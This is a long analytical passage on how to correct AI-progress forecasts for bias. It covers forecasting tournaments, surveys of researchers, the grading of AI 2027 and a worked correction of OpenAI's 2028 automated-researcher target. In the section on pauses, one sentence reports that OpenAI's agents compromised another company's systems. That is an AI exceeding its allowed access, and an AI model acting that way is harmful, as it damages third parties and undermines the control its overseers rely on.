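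Readers can also announce their correction rule before the forecasts arrive. This stops them from choosing whichever correction supports what they already believe, and it can reduce the exaggeration. In the earlier example, investors and the manager settled at $k = 0.5$, with a mean squared error of 0.50. If investors commit to $k = 0.42$, the manager exaggerates about a sixth less and the error falls to 0.46. But once the report is out, investors would do better to use 0.59, because the manager has already exaggerated less, so the commitment works only if the manager expects them to keep to 0.42.

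A source can easily exploit a published correction rule if it controls the number being corrected. A sponsor who knows that officials will add 51 percent for optimism can submit a cost of £66 million to get an adjusted estimate of about £100 million. Officials could counter this by having someone else prepare the original estimate, or by comparing final costs with submitted ones and revising the percentage. But revising it requires final costs, so if a project takes ten years to build, the sponsor may be able to exploit the old percentage for ten years.

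## In which direction have AI forecasts been wrong?

Forecasters in tournaments and surveys have mostly expected too little progress in AI, while people who make bold public claims have mostly expected too much. Before correcting a forecast for bias, a reader needs to know which kind of source it comes from and how the resolved forecasts in the track record were chosen.

In this section, a forecast is too fast if it predicted more progress than occurred, and too slow if it predicted less. These terms are clearer than "too high" and "too low", because a forecast that is too high overestimates progress if it is for a test score, but underestimates it if it is for a date or a cost.

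### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

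| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 0.003 percent chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 0.2 percent. That exaggerates the mistake, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four. If a single development decided all the outcomes, the chance of all four happening could be as high as the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The results are therefore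 closer to one large surprise than to four. ChatGPT came out the month after the tournament ended.

Another problem with the olympiad question is that it asked for the year in which AI would first win gold. A question of this kind can resolve this soon only if the event comes early. If no system had won gold by 2025, the question would still be open and missing from the record.

The participants expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on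 AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts' better figures may therefore partly reflect a habit of expecting a lot of progress in one's own field. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the institute also notes in its short summary of the full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Individual participants did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Those comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of them about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so they provide little evidence about AI in particular.

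### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

Surveys of AI researchers give a longer record, and the direction of the errors changed from one survey to the next. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 published AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. She asked a mostly different group the same questions in summer 2022. Scott Alexander graded both sets of forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, about a year after the second survey.

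The 2016 group's forecasts showed no directional bias. Six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six later, counting as later any that still hadn't happened when their forecast date passed. The 2022 group did much worse, with nine milestones coming earlier than forecast and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening so early. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey, including a poker program's 2019 victory, which the researchers had forecast for 2027.

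But none of the 2022 group's forecast dates had passed when Alexander wrote, since the earliest was 2024. Each milestone could therefore count as early or still open, but not yet as late.

ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and reached five milestones for which researchers had stated waits of 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years. The average log ratio of actual to stated wait for these five is −3.2, so a reader who corrected for it would multiply every stated wait by 0.04 and turn five years into about ten weeks. But that correction ignores the milestones that had not been reached, and 23 of the 29 still open at the time of the survey remained open a year later. The survival formula for censored forecasts includes them and, with waits counted from 2022, gives a median wait of a little over half the stated one. Even that estimate rests on six arrivals, five of them from ChatGPT.

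Alexander suspects that the researchers were partly choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. If a hard but feasible problem always sounds about six years away, the forecast date moves a year later every year. In the six years between the two surveys, the median forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if the researchers had always given the same number of years. People who forecast this way will seem accurate in one period and badly wrong in the next, even though their method hasn't changed. An offset fitted to the 2016 survey would have been zero.

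### Results that arrive before the deadline

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. Its first outcomes appear to continue the pattern from the 2022 tournament.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

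A reader's comment on that article makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five solved. When the panel was surveyed, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 14 percent chance on each problem would get five or more right about one time in twenty by luck, and the question counts the best score of any model. The forecast was still too low by about three problems.

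In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR's 80 percent time horizon would be at the end of the year. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and this horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a system completes 80 percent of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That already exceeded the public's forecast, and later models could still exceed the other two in the more than seven months left in the year.

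Another of the panel's forecasts is close to resolving early. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a wave published in February, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. By July, an analysis from the institute suggested that AI systems had drawn level, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The question remains open because AI has to beat superforecasters, not just match them.

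These results all suggest that forecasts are too slow, but results available before the deadline could hardly suggest anything else. A record score can only rise, so it can pass a forecast in May, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the year ends. Even an unbiased panel's first known errors would therefore all be underestimates. The same selection effect affected Wu and colleagues' test of language models on scientific advances. To find out whether the panel is biased, someone has to score all its 2026 questions together in January 2027, including the less interesting ones.

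### One survey with errors in both directions

The AI Digest survey for 2025 comes closer to a fair test because it had a fixed list of questions and a single deadline. Its 421 respondents were mostly junior people with some AI experience, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written by Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI trends) with the survey's organisers, compares the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

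| Question | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
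| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model that raised the starting scores to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath.)

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too slow and one was too fast. The same respondents were much too slow on revenue and too fast on public concern, so no single offset could have corrected both errors. One participant, who scored their own entry on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too fast on benchmarks and much too slow on revenue. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

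The forecast on SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark where the group predicted too much progress, may have been less wrong than it looks. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down. OpenAI has since audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59 percent of them, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that had not seen the expected answers could have lost marks on all of those problems even if it solved them correctly.

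About half of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, which can be corrected with a newer number, without assuming that the forecasters were biased. The form gave $4.7 billion, which was partly based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The respondents' forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, and it actually grew about 4.8-fold from the later figure. The starting figure was therefore too low by a factor of 1.36 and the predicted growth by a factor of 1.4, which together made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9.

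Some respondents forecasting Cybench scores tried to correct for the AI companies' interest in the results. They reasoned, plausibly, that companies would be reluctant to report a high score because it would suggest dangerous hacking ability and bring scrutiny. So they lowered their forecasts, and Epoch AI thinks this is one of the main reasons the forecasts were 20 points too low.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own from low to medium, changes to which the median respondent had given 60 and 65 percent, respectively. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, to which the median respondent had given 30 percent. It removed a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could resolve. Because OpenAI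 sets these ratings itself, they are weak evidence about how fast the risks grew, though they do show how well outsiders predicted the company's decisions.

### *AI 2027*, graded by its own writers

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI systems automate programming and become far more capable than people during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the same writers, compares the scenario's first months with events. It estimates that measurable progress ran at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so the scenario was too fast.

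How much too fast the predictions were depends on how they are averaged. Grouping the 15 predictions by subject and averaging the groups puts actual progress at between 58 and 66 percent of the predicted pace. Taken individually, the predictions give a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The writers prefer the grouped figure, which to their credit is the less flattering one, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power and they care more about what the systems can do.

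The scenario's individual predictions varied as much as the survey's did. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI, or a company much like it, was worth $500 billion by June, a valuation that OpenAI reached in October. Revenue was slightly underestimated, at $18 billion a year against an actual rate of about $20 billion. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who is apparently one of the graders says that revenue has since pulled further ahead of the scenario. Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against the writers' model, but 0.66 times when measured against the graph published with the scenario, which mistakenly showed a faster curve. An independent judge might well have held the writers to the graph.

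If the 65 percent figure means that events take 1/0.65 times as long as stated, the correction for dates is to lengthen every wait by about 54 percent (a log ratio of 0.43). The writers do something similar when they move the scenario's 2027 events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they get mid-2028 to mid-2030. These figures all come from less than one year of a single scenario, whose predictions tend to be right or wrong together.

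A scenario's timing can also differ from its writers' forecasts. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, the writers' rough median forecast for when AI would outdo the best programmers was 2028, later than in the scenario. They therefore expected slower progress than the grade suggests.

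Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts tended to be too late. In a 2021 blog post about the next five years of AI, he expected American controls on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also wrongly expected a rise in AI-written propaganda. These examples come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an admiring account by a co-writer of the scenario, so nobody should treat them as a random sample. Still, a correction based on his 2021 dates would have moved the dates in *AI 2027* earlier, even though they were already too early.

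Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of when transformative AI would arrive underestimated at least one important factor, the rate of algorithmic progress. A comment under the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Alexander, in which he says she assumed algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when the actual figure was 200 percent. He thinks she predicted spending and the price of computing power well. Her estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper on an image-recognition task that was already easy, which left less room for improvement.

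### Public claims about 2025

On the forum LessWrong, jessicata collects predictions about AI each year and judges them when they come due. Eleven were about 2025. Nine were predictions that something would happen, of which eight were wrong and one was partly right. Elon Musk expected AI that was probably smarter than any single human, and one anonymous account expected AI to replace half of all office workers within six months. Another predicted a score of 75 percent on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score was 37.2 percent. The other two were predictions that AI would fall short of some standard. Gary Marcus's was right, and jessicata's was wrong because reasoning models improved more than she expected.

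She describes the collection as a convenience sample and points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot to happen. The form of the claims also skews the record toward predictions that were too fast. If someone predicts an event by December and it doesn't happen by then, the prediction was too fast. If it happens in March, well before the deadline, the prediction counts as correct, and nobody records that it was too slow. Only a prediction that something *won't* happen can be recorded as too slow, and the list has just two of those. Selection doesn't explain everything, since the eight people were still wrong. But some of them had hedged, including one who gave a 60 percent chance to AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a miss at 60 percent is only weak evidence of a bad forecast.

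The best-known prediction on the list comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In March 2025 he said, in jessicata's shortened quotation, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." She took September as the deadline and marked the prediction false. Commenters disagreed about what would have made it true.

Jessicata rejects one natural reading of Amodei's claim, which counts all lines of code written anywhere, because a short script can produce any number of worthless lines. She would rather count code that large technology companies merge into their products, and expects that AI's share of it was below 90 percent. One reader notes that Amodei was talking about jobs, and suggests that he meant economically useful code. Someone linked an evaluation that found the claim false even for Anthropic's own code. The reader doubted that this was the most generous reading, since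 firms that do routine work might use AI for a larger share of their code than a company building something new, but still thought that Amodei was probably wrong, though perhaps not by much.

The direction of the error is fairly clear, but its size depends on the definition used. Calculating a log ratio requires the date when the share reached 90 percent, and each definition gives a different date. Readers who admire Amodei can therefore choose a definition under which he was wrong by months, while those who expect little of him can choose one that makes it years.

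### Misjudging the present

Forecasters can also be wrong about what AI is doing now, which affects their predictions. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with the AI tools of early 2025 and others without. The programmers and outside experts had predicted that the tools would save time, but the tasks took longer when the programmers used them.

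*AI 2027*, published before the trial, had made the same mistake. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programming in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. On this measure, the scenario was too fast for 2025 largely because its starting point was too high, and the rate of improvement may have been roughly as predicted.

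The trial is good evidence because METR measured how long the work took instead of asking people how much time they had saved. It covers one kind of programmer and one generation of tools, so it doesn't show how useful later tools are. Anthropic has since surveyed its own technical staff, whose median answer was that AI doubled their coding output. They work in a different setting with newer tools, but they were also reporting their own impressions of their employer's product, and the trial shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

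### Is there one offset for interested parties?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists a lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Language models did most of the review's drafting, which the researchers directed and checked. The table gathers the resolved forecasts that are available.

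| Source | Question | Direction | Resolved items | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | AI test scores and olympiad | Too slow | 4 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same tournament | Hydrogen and carbon capture | Too fast | 2 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI milestones | None | 12 misses, 6 each way | Alexander and others |
| AI researchers, 2022 | AI milestones | Too slow, with no late ones possible yet | 9 | Alexander and others |
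| Expert panel, 2025–26 | Coding score | Too slow | 1, known early | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI Digest respondents | Benchmarks | Accurate or too slow, except one | 5 | Survey organisers |
| AI Digest respondents | Risk ratings | Mixed | 3 | OpenAI |
| AI Digest respondents | Revenue | Too slow | 1 | Survey organisers |
| AI Digest respondents | Public concern | Too fast | 1 | Survey organisers |
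| *AI 2027* writers | Benchmarks, money, computing power | Too fast overall, slightly slow on revenue | 15 | The writers |
| Company heads (Amodei, Musk) | AI's share of code, superhuman ability | Too fast | 2 | jessicata |
| Other public commentators | Mostly capabilities | Mostly too fast | 9 | jessicata |
| Programmers and experts | Time saved by AI tools | Too fast | 1 trial | METR |

The roughly sixty items on AI here may be too few to detect a moderate shift in log-odds. That takes about sixty independent yes-or-no questions of one kind, and these items are of different kinds and are not independent. The tournament participants and the 2022 researchers missed the same jump in language models within months of each other, and several rows include the same benchmarks.

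Only two forecasts in this record come from people who run AI companies. Both predicted faster progress than occurred, as most people would guess, but they come from a convenience sample, and the same person judged both. Two errors would be too few to establish a bias even if the record were complete. People with no AI company to promote have erred in both directions, so one can't attribute the company heads' errors to their position without comparing their forecasts with outsiders' forecasts on the same questions, and this record contains none.

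The direction of the error seems to depend somewhat more on the type of question than on the type of source. Surveys were mostly accurate or too slow on test scores and much too slow on revenue, whereas forecasts that AI would replace workers, save programmers' time or alarm the public have been too fast. This could be because a benchmark measures only the system, while the other outcomes also depend on how people work and what they notice. That wouldn't explain the revenue forecasts, because revenue also depends on people. The pattern may also be an artefact, because surveys asked most of the questions about scores, while most of the claims about replacing workers come from that convenience sample.

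Forecasters' revisions are a rough substitute for outcomes. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median AI researcher's date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025. Each group evidently came to think its earlier forecast had been wrong, but in opposite directions. Shifting every AI forecast by the same number of years would therefore have made one group's earlier forecast worse by its own later judgement.

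A third forecast from a company can be checked soon. Anthropic expects what it calls powerful AI, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher had to define the term more precisely so that the forecast could be proved right or wrong, and then put the chance at about 6 percent.

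## How would a company's stated AI timeline be corrected?

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it restated that date and announced that it had met an earlier goal from the same roadmap. This claim is easier to correct than most company claims about advanced AI because it has a date and the beginnings of a track record. But a reader first has to settle what OpenAI has claimed, and most of the numbers in the correction are guesses.

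### A target, a belief or a forecast?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's roadmap in October 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that he planned a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. A writer at The Information took this as a "very specific prediction". But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that chief executive Sam Altman called the dates goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal".

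The wording has varied since. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) described in *Built for broad benefit* an internal belief that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working alongside its own researchers. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported "strong progress" towards an automated researcher that would work under human supervision. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the term means a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

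These are different events, and they could happen years apart. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were already running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. Running time isn't the same as research done, but someone could argue from this figure that the June version had nearly come true, while nobody could argue that about a system that runs its own projects. The correction below uses the October 2025 version because it's the most demanding and is the one the date was given for.

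A target also differs from a median forecast. Suppose OpenAI's researchers privately give the 2028 date a 30 percent chance, and their uncertainty about the logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation of 0.7. The stated wait, from September 2026, is 1.5 years. Their median wait is

$$1.5 \times e^{0.52 \times 0.7} \approx 2.2 \text{ years}.$$

A reader who mistook the target for a median forecast would think these researchers were biased, when they had only set an ambitious target. The reader doesn't need to convert the target to a median if the offset is estimated from past targets, because their average lateness already includes the gap between what companies aim for and what they expect. Doing both would count that gap twice.

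### Did the research intern arrive on time?

OpenAI's research intern goal is the obvious first entry in a track record. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced the goal with a target date of September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it said it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". If that is right, the log ratio of actual to stated wait is about zero.

However, OpenAI both chose the definition and judged whether it had been met. Its September post defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. For the 2028 goal, Altman said in the 2025 livestream that OpenAI meant to build a true automated researcher "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

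The published measurements give some reason for doubt about the intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update with the same main title, estimates that agents succeeded at 13 percent of tasks worth four to eight hours of human work in March and 35 percent in October. So around the time of the announcement, agents were failing most tasks that would take a person a working day, let alone a few days. In the months before September, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases.

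None of this makes the announcement false, because a system that sometimes completes a three-day task "can" carry it out, and the definition includes human direction. But a stricter judge might not count the forecast as met until agents did such tasks reliably. If that took until September 2027, the actual wait would be about 23 months instead of the stated 11, and the log ratio would be 0.74 instead of zero.

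The same measurements allow a rough check on the 2028 date. Between March and October, the log-odds of success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose by 1.28. At that pace, the success rate would reach 80 percent around September 2027, six months before the target. This estimate uses only two data points, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents' success also varied widely by type of work, with a rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

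An autonomous researcher would have to choose its questions too, and progress at that is harder to measure. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Infobae reports that some of them described working out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who handle later training and safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people.

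### The correction, step by step

The only input that comes from OpenAI is the stated wait of 1.5 years. The rest are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Comparable resolved claims | 3 |
| Their average log ratio | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.7 |
| Centre of the bias prior | waits 1.5 times as long as stated |
| Standard deviation of the bias prior | 0.5 |

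An average log ratio of 0.2 means that the three earlier events took about 22 percent longer than stated. Noise of 0.7 means that, after correcting for the bias, about two thirds of events take between half and twice as long as predicted.

The shrinkage formula gives the record a share of

$$k = \frac{3}{3 + 0.7^2/0.5^2} = \frac{3}{4.96} = 0.605,$$

and the estimated bias is

$$\hat b = 0.605 \times 0.2 + 0.395 \times \ln 1.5 = 0.121 + 0.160 = 0.281.$$

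The corrected wait is therefore $1.5 \times e^{0.281}$, or 2.0 years, which moves the median arrival from March to about September 2028.

For the range, the reader needs the uncertainty that remains about the bias as well as the noise in any single claim. The two variances add up to

$$\frac{1}{3/0.49 + 1/0.25} + 0.49 = 0.099 + 0.49 = 0.589,$$

so the standard deviation is 0.767. An 80 percent range extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, which means dividing and multiplying the median by $e^{0.983}$, or 2.67. It runs from 0.7 to 5.3 years, or from about June 2027 to the end of 2031.

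Someone who thinks AI companies have lately been too cautious might centre the prior on waits 0.7 times as long as stated. The table compares this prior with the original and with one centred on no bias.

| Centre of the bias prior | Corrected median wait | 80 percent range | Chance of arrival by March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the stated wait | 2.0 years | 0.7 to 5.3 | 36% |
| The stated wait | 1.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 | 44% |
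| 0.7 times the stated wait | 1.5 years | 0.5 to 3.9 | 51% |

All three rows use the same record, in which events came late. With the 0.7 prior, the correction is still very slightly negative, so its sign comes from the prior. Three claims are too few to outweigh the prior, because their average of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.4. With this much noise, it would take 49 independent claims for an average of 0.2 to be two standard errors from zero.

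The range is also much wider than the correction. In the first row, the correction moves the median by six months, while the range covers more than four and a half years. Nearly all of that width comes from the noise, so knowing the company's exact bias would only shrink the range to between 0.8 and 4.9 years.

OpenAI doesn't really have three comparable resolved claims. If we count only the research intern goal, with a log ratio of zero, $k$ falls to 0.34 and the median wait is 2.0 years with the 1.5 prior and 1.2 years with the 0.7 prior. With the stricter judge's log ratio of 0.74, the 1.5 prior gives 2.5 years. Whether the intern goal was met on time therefore matters about as much as the offset did in the original calculation.

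A log-normal distribution assumes that the event will happen eventually and that nothing interrupts the work, so two further adjustments are worth making. First, OpenAI might abandon or replace its goal. If the reader gives that a 10 percent chance, the probability of arrival by March 2028 in the first row falls from 36 to 32 percent, and the median wait rises from 2.0 to 2.2 years.

Pauses are harder to account for. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies share safety standards. OpenAI has already paused some training for two weeks after its agents compromised another company's systems. A pause adds a fixed amount of time, so pauses totaling six months would turn 2.0 years into 2.5. If OpenAI misses the date because it stopped for safety reasons, the miss is little evidence of whether its staff had misjudged the research. Anyone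 who plans to score the claim in 2028 should therefore decide now whether to deduct pauses.

### Should readers discount company forecasts?

People who argue for a prior above 1 usually start with fundraising. OpenAI announced its roadmap as it completed a restructuring that opened new ways to raise capital (Shah, 2025, *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*).

In the best-known long run of missed dates for another technology, Elon Musk said in almost every year from 2015 that Tesla's cars were about a year from driving themselves. Suppose someone says "next year" ten years in a row and the event comes a year after the last claim. The actual waits are 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 year, and the average log ratio of actual to stated wait is 1.5, so the correction would multiply every stated wait by about 4.5. Centring the prior on that multiplier, with the three assumed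 claims, would give a median wait of 3.1 years for OpenAI's researcher.

These ten claims are weak evidence for such a severe correction. They all share one outcome, so they count as little more than one observation, and it comes from a different company and technology. People also remember Musk's predictions because they failed. A fair prior would need dated targets from many technology companies, chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes.

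Even when a forecast seems to have been pushed back, it can be hard to score. In 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that a model which could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. By 2025 he was giving 2026 or 2027 as a possible date for AI comparable to a country of geniuses. Critics see the same promise with a new date. His defenders reply that holding a conversation is much easier than doing original science, so the statements describe different events. The defenders seem right that the definitions differ, but that also means the earlier forecast can't count in favor of the later one.

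People who object to discounting companies' timelines emphasise that insiders see things outsiders can't. The strongest recent evidence for this view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks reviewing its internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had trained but not released.

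In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

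A reader who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate their progress would have corrected that statement in the wrong direction. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026), which gave it a reason to make its progress sound fast. But it may also have wanted to stay below its own warning threshold, which would have given it a reason to make its progress sound slow. Some AI Digest respondents also guessed wrong about motive when they lowered their forecasts of hacking scores.

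The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people inside the companies had been warning about fast progress all along, and that outsiders should have inferred what the private data looked like. He says METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's findings are somewhat weaker evidence than that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Even an accurate account of the present wouldn't show that the date given for a future system is accurate.

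Inside access doesn't prevent large misjudgements either. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express, while the models were improving about twice as fast as before. The figures measure different things, and faster coding doesn't help much if experiments still have to wait for computing time. But an insider who projected progress from feeling 12 times as productive would probably choose far too early a date.

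Much of this dispute confuses the offset applied to a forecast with the weight given to it. Companies can know more than outsiders and still exaggerate, so their private information is a reason to give their forecasts a lot of weight after correction, not to skip the correction. Incentives justify an offset only if someone can establish their direction, and otherwise justify only a wider prior. The advantage from private information probably fades as the forecast date gets further away. The unreleased models that METR describes had finished training between July and October, which gives insiders a lead of months. That helps with predicting a date 18 months away, but much less with one in 2040.

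### People who expect AI soon go to work on it

A company's forecasts could lean early even if nobody in it exaggerated. People who think human-level AI is near are more likely to join a company trying to build it than people who think it is a century away. In the mid-2010s, the research project AI Impacts compared collections of predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that researchers who worked specifically on human-level AI tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts argued that this selection effect probably makes experts' predictions too early, perhaps by decades.

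A correction can be applied to a claim about the next 18 months if it is expressed as a ratio rather than a number of decades. Suppose that people's estimates of the wait for AI are centred on the truth and that the natural logarithms of those estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7. If the half of people who expect the shortest waits join AI companies, the average of their log estimates is 0.56 too low, and multiplying their stated waits by 1.75 corrects for this. If only the tenth who expect the shortest waits join, the multiplier is 3.4.

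The calculation assumes that opinion as a whole is right, and the surveys of AI researchers give some reason to doubt that. If people in general expect waits twice as long as the true ones, the half who join AI companies will expect waits only about 14 percent too long. A reader who multiplied their waits by 1.75 would bring back the general bias that selection had mostly removed.

Selection also happens outside companies. Someone who thinks AI is overrated may build a career as a critic, and someone who fears it may join a campaign. Inside a company, selection is incomplete. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Selection may also be weakening at the largest AI companies, because many people now join them for the pay.

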